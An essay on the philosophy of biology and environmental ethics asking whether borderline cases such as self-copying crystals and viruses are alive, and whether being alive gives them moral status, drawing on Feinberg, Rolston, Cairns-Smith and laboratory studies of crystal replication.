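# Moral status at the boundary of life, from crystals to ecosystems

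## What being alive means and what moral status means

Some things are neither clearly alive nor clearly lifeless. A virus carries genes and evolves, yet it does almost nothing until it gets inside a cell. A crystal grows in an orderly way, though few people would call it an organism. Doctors can declare a patient dead because the brain has permanently stopped working, even while a ventilator moves the lungs and the heart still beats. Forests, self-copying programs and human embryos raise related puzzles. These cases interest philosophers partly because many people treat being alive as a reason for care. On this view, it is wrong to destroy a living thing on a whim, even if nobody owns it or would miss it. If that is right, deciding that a doubtful case is alive could change people's moral duties.

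Something that is not alive may be dead, like a corpse, or inert, like a stone, because it never lived. Malaterre (2024), in *Is Life Binary or Gradual?*, describes the contrast between life and death as a comparison of one thing at different times, and the contrast between the living and the inert as a comparison of different things at the same time. Abbott and Persson (2026), in *The problem of defining life*, note that metabolism and homeostasis (keeping a steady internal state) bear on both contrasts, while reproduction and evolution reveal little about whether a particular animal is alive, since sterile animals live and no individual evolves. Brain death falls under the first contrast, and crystals, viruses and artefacts fall under the second, which most definitions of life address.

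### Definitions and their counterexamples

A strict definition of life gives conditions that all living things meet and nothing else fully meets, so a single counterexample refutes it. *Life*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists familiar counterexamples. Geological formations are organised, fire processes energy, and prions (misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold) evolve in a sense, though none of these is usually considered alive. Parasites are alive but do not sustain themselves.

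Textbooks usually define life by a list of traits, typically energy use, growth and development, reproduction, homeostasis and evolutionary adaptation. The list rightly excludes crystals, which are ordered and grow, and fires, which use energy and spread, because both lack the other traits. But it also excludes mules, the sterile offspring of a horse and a donkey, which are plainly alive. Loosening the list to include mules would bring fire closer to qualifying. Abbott and Persson also point out that the first four traits belong to individual organisms and the last only to populations, so nothing, whether a horse or a herd, can have every trait on the list.

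A second approach defines life by metabolism, the process by which a living thing takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and maintain itself. Fire is the standard problem case, because a flame keeps its shape while the molecules in it constantly change. One reply is that a flame does not build the apparatus that does its burning, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes and membrane. This stricter idea is called autopoiesis, or self-production, and its critics reply that some machines might satisfy it. Dormant organisms raise the opposite problem, because the definition may exclude them. A bacterial spore can sit for years with its metabolism at or near a standstill and then germinate, and Zimmer, in *What Is Life?*, mentions tardigrades, microscopic animals that can seem inanimate for long stretches. Either the spore is not alive while dormant, or the capacity to metabolise is enough,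 in which case the definition must specify which capacities count.

The third approach defines life by evolution. NASA's working definition is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". It may include viruses, and it again excludes mules. Read literally, it excludes every individual organism, such as a rabbit, because only populations evolve. Abbott and Persson object that the definition is both too broad, because almost anything is a chemical system, and too narrow, because it excludes artificial cells assembled from scratch in a laboratory.

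The usual fix is to apply the test to the lineage rather than the individual, so that a mule counts as living because it comes from populations that reproduce and evolve. This may be good enough for biology, but it is awkward for ethics, since theories that ground duties in life mostly direct those duties at individual organisms. Anyone who bases a mule's claim to good treatment on its ancestors' evolution has to explain why that past matters. Some philosophers try to do this by arguing that natural selection gives organisms ends of their own.

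Defenders of NASA's formula can reply that it is a working definition. Engineers can use it to decide what a probe should look for, and one or two counterexamples do not greatly weaken it. Zimmer reports the same defence from the philosophers Leonardo Bich and Sara Green, who judge such definitions by their effect on research and do not ask for consensus. The philosopher Kelly Smith answers that an experiment settles nothing if nobody is clear what it is meant to detect. Whoever is right, a working definition is a poor basis for a duty. An astrobiologist and a physician may each draw the line where it suits their work, but what anyone owes to a microbe on Mars can hardly depend on what is convenient for researchers.

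### How far the experts disagree

In 2011 the geneticist Edward Trifonov compared 123 definitions of life and concluded that their common core was self-reproduction with variations. According to Zimmer, the biochemist Uwe Meierhenrich objected that a computer virus reproduces itself with variations but is not alive.

For *What Lives?* (2025), a preprint later published in *Biological Theory*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues asked researchers in biology, physics, computer science and engineering whose published work touched on the question to define life in about three sentences, or to argue against defining it. They analyzed 68 answers. Three language models scored every pair of answers from −1 (opposed frameworks) to 1 (full agreement). The team averaged eighteen scores for each pair and grouped the answers by similarity.

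The 68 answers fell into eight clusters, two of which held 45 of them. The 24 answers in the larger cluster described life as a self-maintaining, goal-directed system that processes information. The 21 in the other described it as a self-organising process that uses energy to stay far from equilibrium. In an outlying answer, the physicist Chris Fields defined being alive as being considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive. When the team sorted the answers by theme by hand, the most common theme, self-organisation and similar dynamics, appeared in 29% of them. In 54% of the answers, life was described as a matter of degree.

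Bender and colleagues chose the 68 experts themselves, 41 of whom worked in the United States and two of whom co-wrote the study, and they do not claim that the sample is statistically representative. The clusters are also somewhat uncertain, since the three models, working separately, agreed on how to group only about half of the pairs. The scores compare wording, and two researchers with conflicting definitions might still agree on which things are alive, just as two people can disagree about what a game is and still agree that chess is one. The study is therefore better evidence that specialists disagree about why things are alive than that they disagree about which things are. Some of the experts also question whether a definition is possible or useful at all in their email exchange, which Kofman, Adami and colleagues (2026) published almost word for word in *Defining Life*.

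Abbott and Persson, an evolutionary biologist and a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, started from particular things. They borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Games, for example, have no single feature in common, and people recognise them by overlapping similarities. Life might work the same way. They collected about thirty criteria from textbooks and research papers, chose 32 entities ranging from humans and brewer's yeast to snowflakes and memes, and marked whether each entity met each criterion. Zimmer's earlier account of the project describes a 2019 survey in which scientists and other scholars did the marking. In the published paper, the marks are Abbott and Persson's own judgements, reached by discussing the awkward cases with each other.

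A statistical grouping of the marks gave two main clusters, one mostly living and one mostly non-living. Among the doubtful cases, red blood cells and sperm, which met 14 or 15 criteria, fell in the mostly living cluster, next to parasitic bacteria, while viruses, which met 12 or 13, fell in the other. Abbott and Persson also tested whether the criteria could predict the label. Seven entities were ambiguous, so they ran the test twice. When they labelled all seven "non-living", two criteria, feeding and homeostasis, sorted every entity correctly. When they labelled all seven "living", the method got 14 out of 32 right, or 44%. Since 24 entities were then labelled living, a rule that labelled everything living would have got 75%.

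The good result is therefore less impressive than it looks. Feeding and homeostasis draw a clean line once someone has decided that viruses, sperm and red blood cells fall outside it, but they don't help with that decision. The criteria that might be most useful for recognising unfamiliar life, such as order and adaptation to the environment, were among the worst at separating familiar life from non-life. Lund University presents the project as a possible basis for ethical, legal and practical approaches, and it may work as one for the clear cases. Experts are split on the boundary cases. Abbott also informally asked 40 professional biologists at Lund whether viruses are alive, and they divided almost exactly in half.

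### Doubts about the question itself

According to Persson's *Life, Definition of*, a minority think the search for a definition of life is fruitless. They hold this view for different reasons, which have different consequences for ethics.

The British biochemist N. W. Pirie, who worked on plant viruses, argued in 1937 that the terms "life" and "living" have no precise meaning. In *Some assumptions underlying discussion on the origins of life*, Pirie (1957) complained that people still asked virus researchers whether their material was alive or, more often, told them dogmatically that it was or was not. He thought the criteria for dividing the living from the non-living "wholly arbitrary". In his view, people can at most report that they prefer not to call a system living if it lacks a certain proportion of the qualities on some list. If Pirie is right, it is hard to see how a duty to a virus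 could depend on whether we call it alive, since we don't acquire duties by choosing a shorter list.

Carol Cleland, a philosopher who has worked with NASA's astrobiologists, thinks there is a fact about what life is, but that definitions are the wrong tool for discovering it. Alchemists classed several liquids, including strong acids, as kinds of water, and a more careful definition would not have corrected them. Molecular theory did, by showing that water is H2O. There is no comparable theory of life yet, and all known life shares one origin, so it is a poor sample for developing one. Ethicists who accept Cleland's view should expect the boundary of life to move, perhaps a long way, and should not base much on where it is now drawn.

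Machery (2011), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless. "Life" is either the everyday concept behind ordinary people's judgements or a technical concept belonging to some science. If it is the everyday one, no definition will capture it, because the psychology of concepts shows that people do not sort things by necessary and sufficient conditions. If it is the technical one, a definition may be possible, but the project is pointless, because each discipline can define the term to suit its own work and nothing makes one of the results the definition of life. Machery also explains why the debate never ends. A scientist who rejects a rival's definition by citing mules needs the rival to agree that mules are alive. Since the two disagree about the technical concept, that agreement has to come from the everyday one,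 which has no definition.

Machery lists environmental ethics among the fields where people have wanted a definition of life, and advises ethicists, like everyone else, to stop looking for one. The second half of the dilemma does apply to ethics. An ethicist could stipulate a meaning for "alive", but to choose a good one they would already need to know which features of a thing create duties towards it, so the definition would restate a moral conclusion reached by other means.

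The most radical sceptic is Benovsky, in *Nothing is alive (we only say so)*. He finds an objection to each of the usual definitions of life and blames the vagueness of the word, arguing that vagueness lies in language and not in the world. His example is Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*. An observer can find out Data's weight, that he talks and that he plays the violin. Beyond such facts, Benovsky argues, there is no fact about whether Data is alive, and someone who calls him alive is only expressing an interest in some of his features. He concludes that scientists should drop the question and ask which things reproduce, metabolise or evolve.

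An obvious objection is that a property can be real even if it consists entirely in other properties. Having a fever consists in facts about body temperature, and it is vague where a fever begins, but people do have fevers. Benovsky concedes that the argument from vagueness is not conclusive, and also appeals to parsimony: science can describe everything it needs to without a property of being alive, so we have no reason to believe in one. Even if he is right, much of ethics would stay the same, because he regards consciousness as a genuine property and duties can still rest on it. Anyone who bases duties on life would have to say which of the underlying features matters, and that may be a better question than whether something is alive.

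### Life by degrees, and the heap

A milder response to the borderline cases keeps the word "alive" but gives up the sharp line between living and nonliving things. Malaterre contrasts the view that everything is either alive or not with a gradualist view, on which some things are clearly alive, some clearly are not, and some are more or less alive. He sets up a scale with simple molecules such as carbon dioxide at the bottom and an undoubted organism, such as the gut bacterium *E. coli*, at the top. He then scores an entity on each of the things that organisms do, such as keeping themselves distinct from their surroundings. A pore in a mineral does this badly, a bubble of fatty acids does it better, and a membrane with its own molecular pumps does it better still. Together the scores make up the entity's "lifeness signature", and they can be averaged.

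Separate scores are more informative than an average because two entities can fall short in opposite ways. A giant virus stores a great deal of genetic information but cannot make all the components it needs to replicate. Some bacteria that live inside other cells have lost much of their genetic information but still make many of their own components. Both might have the same average score, which would hide the differences that biologists and moral philosophers most want to know about.

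Malaterre considers the objection that few intermediates between nonliving and living things are known, so a sudden jump might be hidden in the gaps between them. He replies that this is possible, but that each new intermediate leaves less room for a jump. He also holds that the degree to which a thing is alive is an objective fact, even though different sciences draw the line differently. That seems too strong, because somebody has to choose which capacities count and how much weight each one gets. Malaterre suggests identifying the capacities through a computer analysis of what scientists write about each entity, but this measures the scientists' interests as well as the entity. Life can still be a matter of degree, but on a family of scales rather than a single one.

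Gradual change of this kind makes a word vague, meaning that it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply even when all the facts are known. The classic example is a heap of sand. If ten thousand grains, suitably piled, make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then removing 9,999 grains one at a time leaves a heap of one grain. An argument like this, which moves from a clear case by small, seemingly harmless steps to an absurd conclusion, is called a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong, but almost all agree that it does, and that a heap differs from a grain even without a sharp line between them.

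A chemist could build a gradual series from a soup of molecules to a bacterium by adding one molecule at a time. But some disputed cases are not of this sort. A virus easily meets an evolutionary test for life but fails a metabolic one outright, and the two criteria would still conflict even if each had a precise cutoff. Settling the status of viruses therefore requires choosing between criteria, rather than picking a point on an agreed scale as we do when we decide how many grains make a heap.

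### What it is to have moral status

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means there are moral reasons to treat the entity in certain ways for its own sake, whatever the consequences for others. Anything with moral status is a moral patient, even if it cannot act morally itself. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but has no duties.

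A thing has moral status only if it matters morally for its own sake. Everyone has a reason not to slash a painting by Vermeer, but the reason concerns the people who would lose it. Immanuel Kant similarly thought that cruelty to animals is wrong because it may make a person more likely to mistreat human beings. On his account, we can have a serious duty not to beat a dog even though the dog has no moral status. So rules that protect a thing do not by themselves show that it has moral status. Forest laws, burial customs and bans on destroying embryos might all rest on what forests, dead bodies and embryos mean to people.

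The American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster distinguished whether a thing counts morally from how much it counts in his 1978 paper "On Being Morally Considerable". He used "considerability" for what most writers now call moral status, and "significance" for the weight that a moral patient's interests carry against those of others. Someone can therefore hold that a bacterium has moral status but so little significance that hand-washing needs no justification. The objection that giving simple organisms moral status would make hand-washing a serious wrong shows at most that their significance is low.

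The strength of our reasons to save a being is an unreliable guide even to its moral significance. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold that death is a much smaller loss for most animals than for a typical adult human. If they are right, there is far more reason to save such a human than a rabbit, even if the two have the same moral status, because the human has more to lose. Some philosophers also believe that moral status itself comes in degrees, and that the highest degree, full moral status, forbids killing a being even to save several others. If moral status does come in degrees, there may be a threshold, a degree of some property at which moral status, or a higher level of it, begins.

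Three views about who has moral status recur in the debate. Under sentientism, all and only sentient beings have it, meaning those that can have experiences that feel good or bad. Singer, its best-known defender, argues that a being without the capacity to suffer or enjoy has no interests to consider. Under biocentrism, every living organism has moral status, sentient or not. Paul Taylor developed this view most fully in *Respect for Nature* (1986), and Goodpaster also took being alive to be the test. Under ecocentrism, moral status extends to wholes such as species and ecosystems. Ecocentrists usually start from the "land ethic" of the American forester Aldo Leopold, who in 1949 enlarged the moral community to include soils, waters, plants and animals.

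For a biocentrist, being alive decides whether something has moral status. For a sentientist, it is at most a clue, since an oak is alive but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. An ecocentrist may hardly need the concept, because a river can belong to the community without being an organism.

### From being alive to having a claim

The reasoning that leads from life to duty usually has three steps:

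1. This thing is alive.
2. Living things have a good of their own, so this thing has one.
3. People owe consideration to whatever has a good of its own, so they owe it to this thing.

Something has a good of its own if things can go well or badly for it, whether or not it feels anything. Drought is bad for an oak even if nobody wants its timber or shade. Rust on a car ordinarily seems bad only for the owner.

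Most of the scientific disagreement is about the first step, including all of the biologists' dispute over viruses, and so are the doubts of Pirie and Benovsky. Someone who doubts the second step can accept that a bacterium is alive and ask why its chemistry amounts to faring well or badly when a flame's does not. Someone who doubts the third step can accept that an oak has a good of its own and deny that this gives anyone a duty. Sentientists take this position, holding that drought harms the tree but that nothing matters to it. New laboratory evidence could change minds about the first step, and perhaps about the second if it showed that an organism regulates itself in some unsuspected way, but it is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle the third.

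Being alive may matter little in this argument, because the third step mentions only a good of one's own. By the same reasoning, a nonliving thing that had such a good would deserve consideration, and the plainest example would be a machine that felt pain. A living thing without a good of its own would not deserve consideration just because it was alive. Machery reports the view, which he traces to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, that progress in environmental ethics depends on a definition of life. That would be true only if being alive mattered morally in some way that having a good of one's own did not already cover, or if it were the best available sign of having such a good. Biocentrists tend to believe the second, and we can tell whether they are right only by examining particular cases.

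Four questions apply to each case. Is it alive? Does it have a good of its own? What do people owe it? If biologists changed their answer to the first question, would the answer to the third change too?

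## Crystals that grow and copy themselves

Crystals grow, and a piece broken off one can start another, though hardly anyone thinks a grain of salt is alive. Some crystals also pass their flaws on to the pieces. In the 1960s a Scottish chemist proposed that crystals of this kind were the first things on Earth to evolve, and researchers have since built crystals that copy information.

### How a crystal passes on its flaws

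A crystal is a solid whose atoms or molecules repeat in a regular pattern. Crystals can form in a solution that contains more dissolved material than it can hold for long, such as hot sugar water that has cooled. Molecules from the solution stick best where they touch the most neighbours, along the edge of an unfinished layer, so a layer tends to fill up once it has begun. Starting a new crystal is harder, because a few molecules that meet by chance usually drift apart before the cluster is big enough to last. A fragment of an existing crystal, called a seed, provides a surface to grow on, so chemists add one when they want crystals quickly.

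The new crystal has the same structure as its seed, but this is inheritance only in a weak sense, since a salt solution without a seed would eventually have produced the same salt. Biological heredity needs several possible versions, each of which gives rise to more of its own kind. The flaws in real crystals, which include stray atoms, layers stacked in irregular order, and faults called dislocations, can supply these versions. In a screw dislocation, the layers wind around a line through the crystal like the ramp of a multi-storey car park. The step where the ramp meets the surface never fills up, so growth continues there and builds a low spiral hill called a growth hillock. A piece split from the crystal still has the line running through it, and the spiral continues when the piece grows.

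New layers generally repeat the faults of the layers beneath them. According to *The Origin of Life*, a website that promotes the crystal theory, this happens because correcting a fault brings no gain in energy. A crystal therefore copies its pattern of faults as it grows, and breakage produces more crystals with that pattern.

### Cairns-Smith's clay genes

Graham Cairns-Smith, an organic chemist at the University of Glasgow, based a theory of the origin of life on this process. He thought the nucleic acids and proteins of modern cells are too complex a system to have formed directly from simple ingredients. As he told Leslie Mullen in an interview for *Life's Crystal Code*, "a simpler kind of evolution came first", and it later produced the molecules of life.

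Cairns-Smith's main candidates were clay minerals, which form from silicates in water. Some clay crystals are stacks of different kinds of regular layers in no fixed order. He compared the order of the layers to the order of the bases in DNA. If such a crystal grows by extending its layers sideways and then breaks across the stack, each piece has the whole sequence.

Evolution also requires that some sequences spread better than others because of their effects. In a common illustration, a sticky clay silts up a stream, the bed dries out, and the wind carries the dust to other streams, where it seeds more sticky clay. Cairns-Smith particularly favored chlorite, a clay mineral that can coat the grains inside sandstone without blocking the water that flows between them. He supposed that clays at some stage gathered organic molecules on their surfaces, and that these molecules eventually became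 able to copy themselves without the clay.

The University of Bradford's *Expert opinion*, which marked the theory's fiftieth anniversary, calls the inheritance of crystal patterns generally accepted. It finds no experimental support for the takeover by organic molecules, but adds that few people have looked for it. It also describes crystals that acquire a heritable change that makes them break more easily than their parents and so multiply faster, which is a small case of variation affecting reproduction.

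Other scientists discount the theory because life today shows no sign of an inorganic origin. A complete takeover would leave no such sign, which weakens the objection but also means that studying modern organisms is unlikely to confirm the theory.

### Two laboratory tests

Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues (2007), in *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis*, asked whether the positions of parallel screw dislocations in a crystal could store information, like the holes in a punched computer card. They used potassium hydrogen phthalate, which forms flat crystals with many screw dislocations. The substance suited a clean experiment, though it had nothing to do with the early Earth. The team located the growth hillocks with several kinds of microscope and quantified their arrangement with fractal analysis. Then they split "mother" crystals, let the pieces keep growing in a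 solution with a fluorescent dye that labels hillocks, and looked for the mothers' patterns in the fluorescence of the "daughters".

The daughters repeated their mothers' flaws but also acquired many new ones. Dislocations could work as genes only if the inherited flaws outweighed the new ones, and they did not. Bart Kahr, who led the work, concluded that the crystals copied too unreliably to carry information from one generation to the next. This does not refute Cairns-Smith, who was mainly interested in clays and the order of their layers.

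*Robust self-replication of combinatorial information via crystal growth and scission* (Schulman, Yurke and Winfree, 2012) describes crystals designed to copy information well. The crystals are long ribbons of DNA tiles, which are small structures woven from short DNA strands. Each tile has loose ends that bind only to matching ends on other tiles. The sequence of tiles across a ribbon encodes a string of 0s and 1s, and each new layer at the end of the ribbon repeats the layer before it. The researchers broke the ribbons by mechanical force, and each break exposed new ends, or growth fronts, where copying could continue. The process used no enzymes, which cells need to copy their DNA and separate the strands.

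The tiles copied 99.98% of bits correctly, an error rate of one in 5,000. Each growth front made about 40 copies of the sequence per generation, and after two generations 78% of the four-bit sequences were correct. At that error rate, a four-bit sequence is copied correctly about 99.9% of the time in a single copying, so the drop to 78% must come from errors that build up over many layers, from crystals that start without a parent, or from both. *Enzyme-Free Exponential Amplification via Growth and Scission of Crisscross Ribbons*, which describes later ribbons that split by a chemical reaction while they grow, warns that crystals starting without a parent can quickly use up all the raw material.

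Schulman and colleagues calculate that their process is accurate enough, in principle, to multiply a four-bit sequence a thousandfold with half the copies correct, and to support Darwinian evolution, but they did not observe evolution. A four-bit sequence has only sixteen versions, and in this experiment the version a crystal carried made no difference to it. Caltech, where the work began, acknowledged in its announcement that copying a sequence accurately is not enough to start evolution. The sequence would also have to shape the crystal in a way that affected its survival. In *Self-replication and evolution of DNA crystals* (2005), Schulman and Winfree had already proposed designing the tiles so that growth favours some sequences over others.

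### Which definitions would let them in

According to Mullen, Cairns-Smith thought his clay crystals were no more alive than a sample of DNA. He was proposing that they were the first genes, not that they were organisms.

Definitions of life based on evolution are the most inclusive. Trifonov's formula, self-reproduction with variations, fits the DNA ribbons fairly well, since they multiply and occasionally miscopy a bit of information. The ribbons might one day evolve, as NASA's definition requires, but it is doubtful that they meet its other requirement of being "self-sustaining", because researchers make the tiles and break the crystals. Irene Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles, reads that word less strictly. She told Chemistry World, for *Great strides have been made in the lab with chemical systems*, that a set of self-copying ligases (molecules that join other molecules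 together) already fulfils NASA's definition, although chemists supply its ingredients too. On her reading, DNA crystals would also fulfil it once selection acted on them.

No crystal described so far meets a metabolic definition of life, because a crystal only arranges molecules that the solution already contains. Crystal growth also stops as material leaves the solution and the system approaches equilibrium, whereas many of the experts whom Bender and colleagues questioned described life as a process that stays far from equilibrium. Crystals that copy themselves come closer to the textbook list than ordinary crystals do, since they arguably reproduce, but they still do not regulate an internal state. On Malaterre's separate scales, a DNA ribbon would score fairly well for copying information and close to zero for most other things.

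### Why Feinberg thinks nobody owes a crystal anything

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) that nothing like a rock can have rights. He thought it makes no more sense to deny rights to a rock than to grant them, so his point was not that rocks are too lowly to deserve them. We may still have duties *regarding* a rock or a building, but these are not duties *to* it. For example, caretakers should keep the Taj Mahal in good repair for the sake of a nation's pride and the pleasure of art lovers, although nobody can help or hurt the building itself.

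Feinberg gives two reasons for tying rights to interests. Someone else must be able to represent a right-holder, as a lawyer represents a baby, and something without interests cannot be represented. A right-holder must also be able to benefit, and something without interests cannot benefit. He holds that interests are built out of wants, drives and aims, which he calls a "conative life". Mere things have no conative life, so they have no interests and no good of their own.

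This argument is about rights, but it also applies to moral status, which something might have without having rights. If a crystal has no "sake", it cannot matter for its own sake, so it has no moral status.

Feinberg separates two meanings of "need" that matter when people speak of what a crystal needs. A car needs petrol to run, but an empty tank does not harm it. A child needs food in the further sense that going without harms the child. A crystal needs a strong solution only in the way that a car needs petrol. Similarly, a chip maker regards a dislocation in silicon, one of the growth flaws described above, as a defect, while a chemist who wants crystals quickly may welcome one because it speeds up growth. Nothing about the crystal itself makes either of them right.

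Feinberg's list of the ingredients of conative life runs from conscious wishes down to "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". Trees have all three of the quoted ingredients, and a crystal has at least a direction of growth, because its structure determines which faces advance fastest. Read literally, the list would include trees and might also include crystals. Feinberg excludes both later in the essay. He says that an interest requires desires, and desires require something like belief, so a creature without even rudimentary cognition has no interests.

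This stricter test excludes crystals, but it also excludes trees. Anyone who thinks drought is bad for an oak needs a looser test, and must then explain why a crystal fails it. Growth and repair can't be the explanation, because crystals grow too, and a chipped crystal put back into its solution fills in the missing corner. The best answer is probably that the two repair themselves for different reasons. Molecules settle on the broken part of a crystal because its rough surface gives them more places to stick. An oak seals a wound with tissue that evolved because sealing wounds helped its ancestors survive.

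### Rolston and the Angel Hair

The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III, one of the founders of environmental ethics, thinks that even some lifeless things have a claim on us. According to Ned Hettinger's notes on Rolston's 1994 book *Conserving Natural Value* (*Rolston, CNV, Chap VI*), Rolston sees crystals, volcanoes, geysers, moons and canyons as natural kinds with an integrity of their own, though not the integrity of an organism. They stand out from their background, have beginnings and endings, and are creative products of nature. His example among crystals is the Angel Hair in Mammoth Cave, Kentucky, a growth of fine crystal threads that people protect even though this means keeping visitors away.

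Rolston thinks such things deserve appreciation and that some ways of treating them are disrespectful. He objects to spray-painting cave walls, putting soap in geysers (which can set them off) and carving a president's head into Half Dome, the granite peak in Yosemite. He thinks clouds and dust devils create no such obligations, because they have little integrative process and are too short-lived.

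The closed cave passage seems to suggest that Rolston thinks we owe this respect to the crystal, since the closure burdens people without giving them a view in return. But Feinberg could explain the closure without any duty to the crystal. People may be glad that the threads exist even if they never see them, and a crowd this year could destroy them for everyone born later.

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley introduced a thought experiment that removes these human interests. Suppose the last person alive, with nobody to come after, smashes the Angel Hair for fun. On Feinberg's view this person wrongs nobody. Many readers still feel that something is wrong, and Rolston can appeal to that feeling, but it may be a judgement about the person. Thomas Hill argued in 1983 that we should ask what sort of person would wantonly destroy a piece of nature, and that such a person may lack humility.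 Cruelty to a dog can also reveal a bad character, but the dog is a victim, and we have not yet found a victim in the cave.

Rolston leaves room for this reading in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* (1986), where he argues that people should preserve "projects of formed integrity" on other planets as well as on Earth. He says an ethicist who is reluctant to speak of duty can speak of "ideals of attitude" instead. He allows that one could treat several of his rules as ideals of human excellence, though he thinks they also express respect for what nature has produced. Nature's productivity seems to matter most to him. *Religion in Rolston's Environmental Ethics* quotes his view that "the projective system is fundamentally the most valuable phenomenon of all". Perhaps, then, the Angel Hair matters much as a Vermeer does, as an admirable work, except that nature made it.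 That would give us reasons to protect it that do not depend on anyone's enjoyment, but it would not give the crystal a good of its own, and so would not give it moral status.

Rolston's line around these works is also hard to defend. A snow crystal may last only minutes, so it seems to qualify because it is a crystal and to fail because it is temporary. A dust devil keeps its shape while air streams through it, which looks like more of a process than anything happening in a thread of mineral. If a short life disqualifies a cloud, it is unclear why it shouldn't also count against a mayfly. Rolston would say that the mayfly defends its life and the cloud does not, but that distinction does not depend on how long either lasts.

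Rolston's 1986 essay offers a different test. He finds a baseline value in every rock and cloud, but considers it too slight and too widespread to guide action. In his view, particular respect begins roughly where a place deserves a proper name for what it is in itself. Yet one of his test cases for protection is a storm, Jupiter's Great Red Spot. He would also let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the Moon's Mare Imbrium, even though it has a name, but not in the crater Tycho, which he considers more historically interesting.

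Rolston can reply that names given for mapmakers' convenience do not count, and that the Red Spot is far more distinctive than an ordinary cloud. He also does not need a sharp line, since integrity can come in degrees and people can give more protection where there is more of it. That would be a sensible policy for parks and space agencies. But people name what is large and lasting by human standards, and observers who lived for only a few seconds might well name dust devils.

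The crystals that copy themselves do badly on this test. Cairns-Smith's clays would be microscopic, common and nameless, so they would have only the baseline value that every rock has. The DNA ribbons are made in a laboratory, and Rolston's respect is for works of wild nature. Under his theory, the Angel Hair, which is not known to copy anything, ranks above the crystals that come closest to being alive.

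### If replicating crystals counted as alive

If biologists widened the definition of life to include crystals that copy sequences, Feinberg would still have no reason to think we owe them anything. He agrees that trees are alive and says expressly that they are not mere things, yet he denies that they have interests, because they have no beliefs or desires, and so he thinks nobody owes them anything. He would need evidence that a crystal could want something before he changed his mind about crystals.

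Rolston (1994), in *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, argues that a plant has a good of its own, even though it feels nothing. Unlike an inert rock, it has genes carrying information that directs its growth and repair, and it defends a particular physical state, which he calls a valued state. Relabelling a crystal under the new definition would not give it these features. The DNA ribbons do carry information, but it directs only its own copying, and a wrong bit is a mistake only by the standards of the people who designed the tiles.

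It could make more difference if geologists found a clay whose layer sequence had spread because it made the clay sticky and so silted up streams. The clay would then have a feature that exists because of its effects. On an etiological account, a thing's ends are the effects for which it, or its parts, were selected, so such a clay would have ends. Rolston himself writes that "it is difficult to dissociate the idea of value from natural selection". He could still say that the clay defends nothing, or that its good counts for almost nothing, but he could not easily dismiss it as an inert rock.

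In that case the clay's history would change his view, whether or not anyone called the clay alive. Only someone who, like Goodpaster, makes being alive the test of moral status would have to reconsider the moral status of mud in a stream bed because biologists had redefined life.

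## Viruses and the remaining stocks of smallpox

Viruses have the long history of natural selection that the imagined clay would need. A virus has its shell, surface proteins and genes because earlier viruses that had them left more copies. Yet between hosts it is about as active as a grain of salt. Biologists have disagreed for most of a century about whether viruses are alive. Since smallpox died out, governments have also disagreed about whether to destroy the last samples of the virus that caused it. The two disputes are less closely related than they might seem.

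### Inside the cell and outside it

Outside a cell, a virus is a particle, or virion, made of genes inside a protein shell, sometimes with a fatty envelope. It takes in no food, makes no proteins and does not grow. Particles drift in air or water until one happens to touch a cell whose surface molecules fit its own proteins. The particle or its genes then enter the cell, where ribosomes, which build proteins, read the viral genes much as they read the cell's own. Some of the resulting proteins copy the viral genes or block the cell's defences, and others assemble into new shells. The virus comes apart on entry and the cell builds new particles from parts, whereas a bacterium reproduces by growing and splitting in two.

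Variola, the smallpox virus, is more self-sufficient than most viruses. Its particles carry enzymes that transcribe its genes, and it copies its DNA without entering the cell's nucleus. It still depends on the cell for ribosomes, energy and raw materials.

In 1935 the American chemist Wendell Stanley purified tobacco mosaic virus, which mottles the leaves of tobacco plants, into needle-like crystals. He could dissolve the needles and crystallise them again, and the material still infected healthy plants. Stanley thought it was pure protein. Frederick Bawden and N. W. Pirie, whose doubts about the word "life" came partly from this work, soon showed that it also contained a little RNA, which later proved to carry the virus's genes.

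Particles can crystallise if they are similar enough to pack together in a regular pattern, so Stanley's crystals are not good evidence that viruses are mere chemicals, although people often cite them as such. The crystals do show that a virion can be completely inert and still infect, but the same is more or less true of a bacterial spore. The crystals also don't copy themselves as the DNA ribbons do, since copying starts only after they dissolve and a particle gets into a leaf.

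*On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (Koh and Ling, 2013) cites an introductory microbiology course in which 79% of students changed their opinions when they debated whether viruses are alive, compared with 56% for genetic engineering and 25% for childhood immunisation. These figures do not show which way the students moved, so they are not evidence for either answer. They suggest that people hold their first opinion on viruses lightly, perhaps because it rests on whichever definition they met first.

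Laypeople tend to consider viruses alive. In *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, a 2022 study, 79% of participants called the COVID-19 virus alive, compared with 97% for animals such as horses and 89% for trees and grass. Virologists are more divided. *Learning about the nature of science through the critical and reflective reading* quotes the virologist Margarita Del Val, who thought in 2020 that the coronavirus was alive but knew that colleagues disagreed, especially those who study the origin of life.

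### The tree of life and the infected cell

In 2009 the biologists David Moreira and Purificación López-García published ten reasons to exclude viruses from the tree of life, the diagram of descent that joins all cells to a common ancestor. Biologists build the tree mainly from genes that every cell has, especially those for the ribosome. Viruses have no ribosomes, and no single gene occurs in all of them, so they probably arose several times and don't belong on a single branch. Some viruses carry genes like those of cells, but Moreira and López-García argued that they mostly picked these up from their hosts. A tree based on such genes would show which hosts a virus had infected rather than its ancestry. They also argued that viruses are not alive, because they cannot maintain themselves.

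Most of these reasons concern ancestry, which is separate from whether something is alive. Microbes that originated independently on another planet would also have no place on Earth's tree of life, and nobody would conclude that they were lifeless. Only the point about self-maintenance bears directly on whether viruses are alive, and it is the familiar metabolic test.

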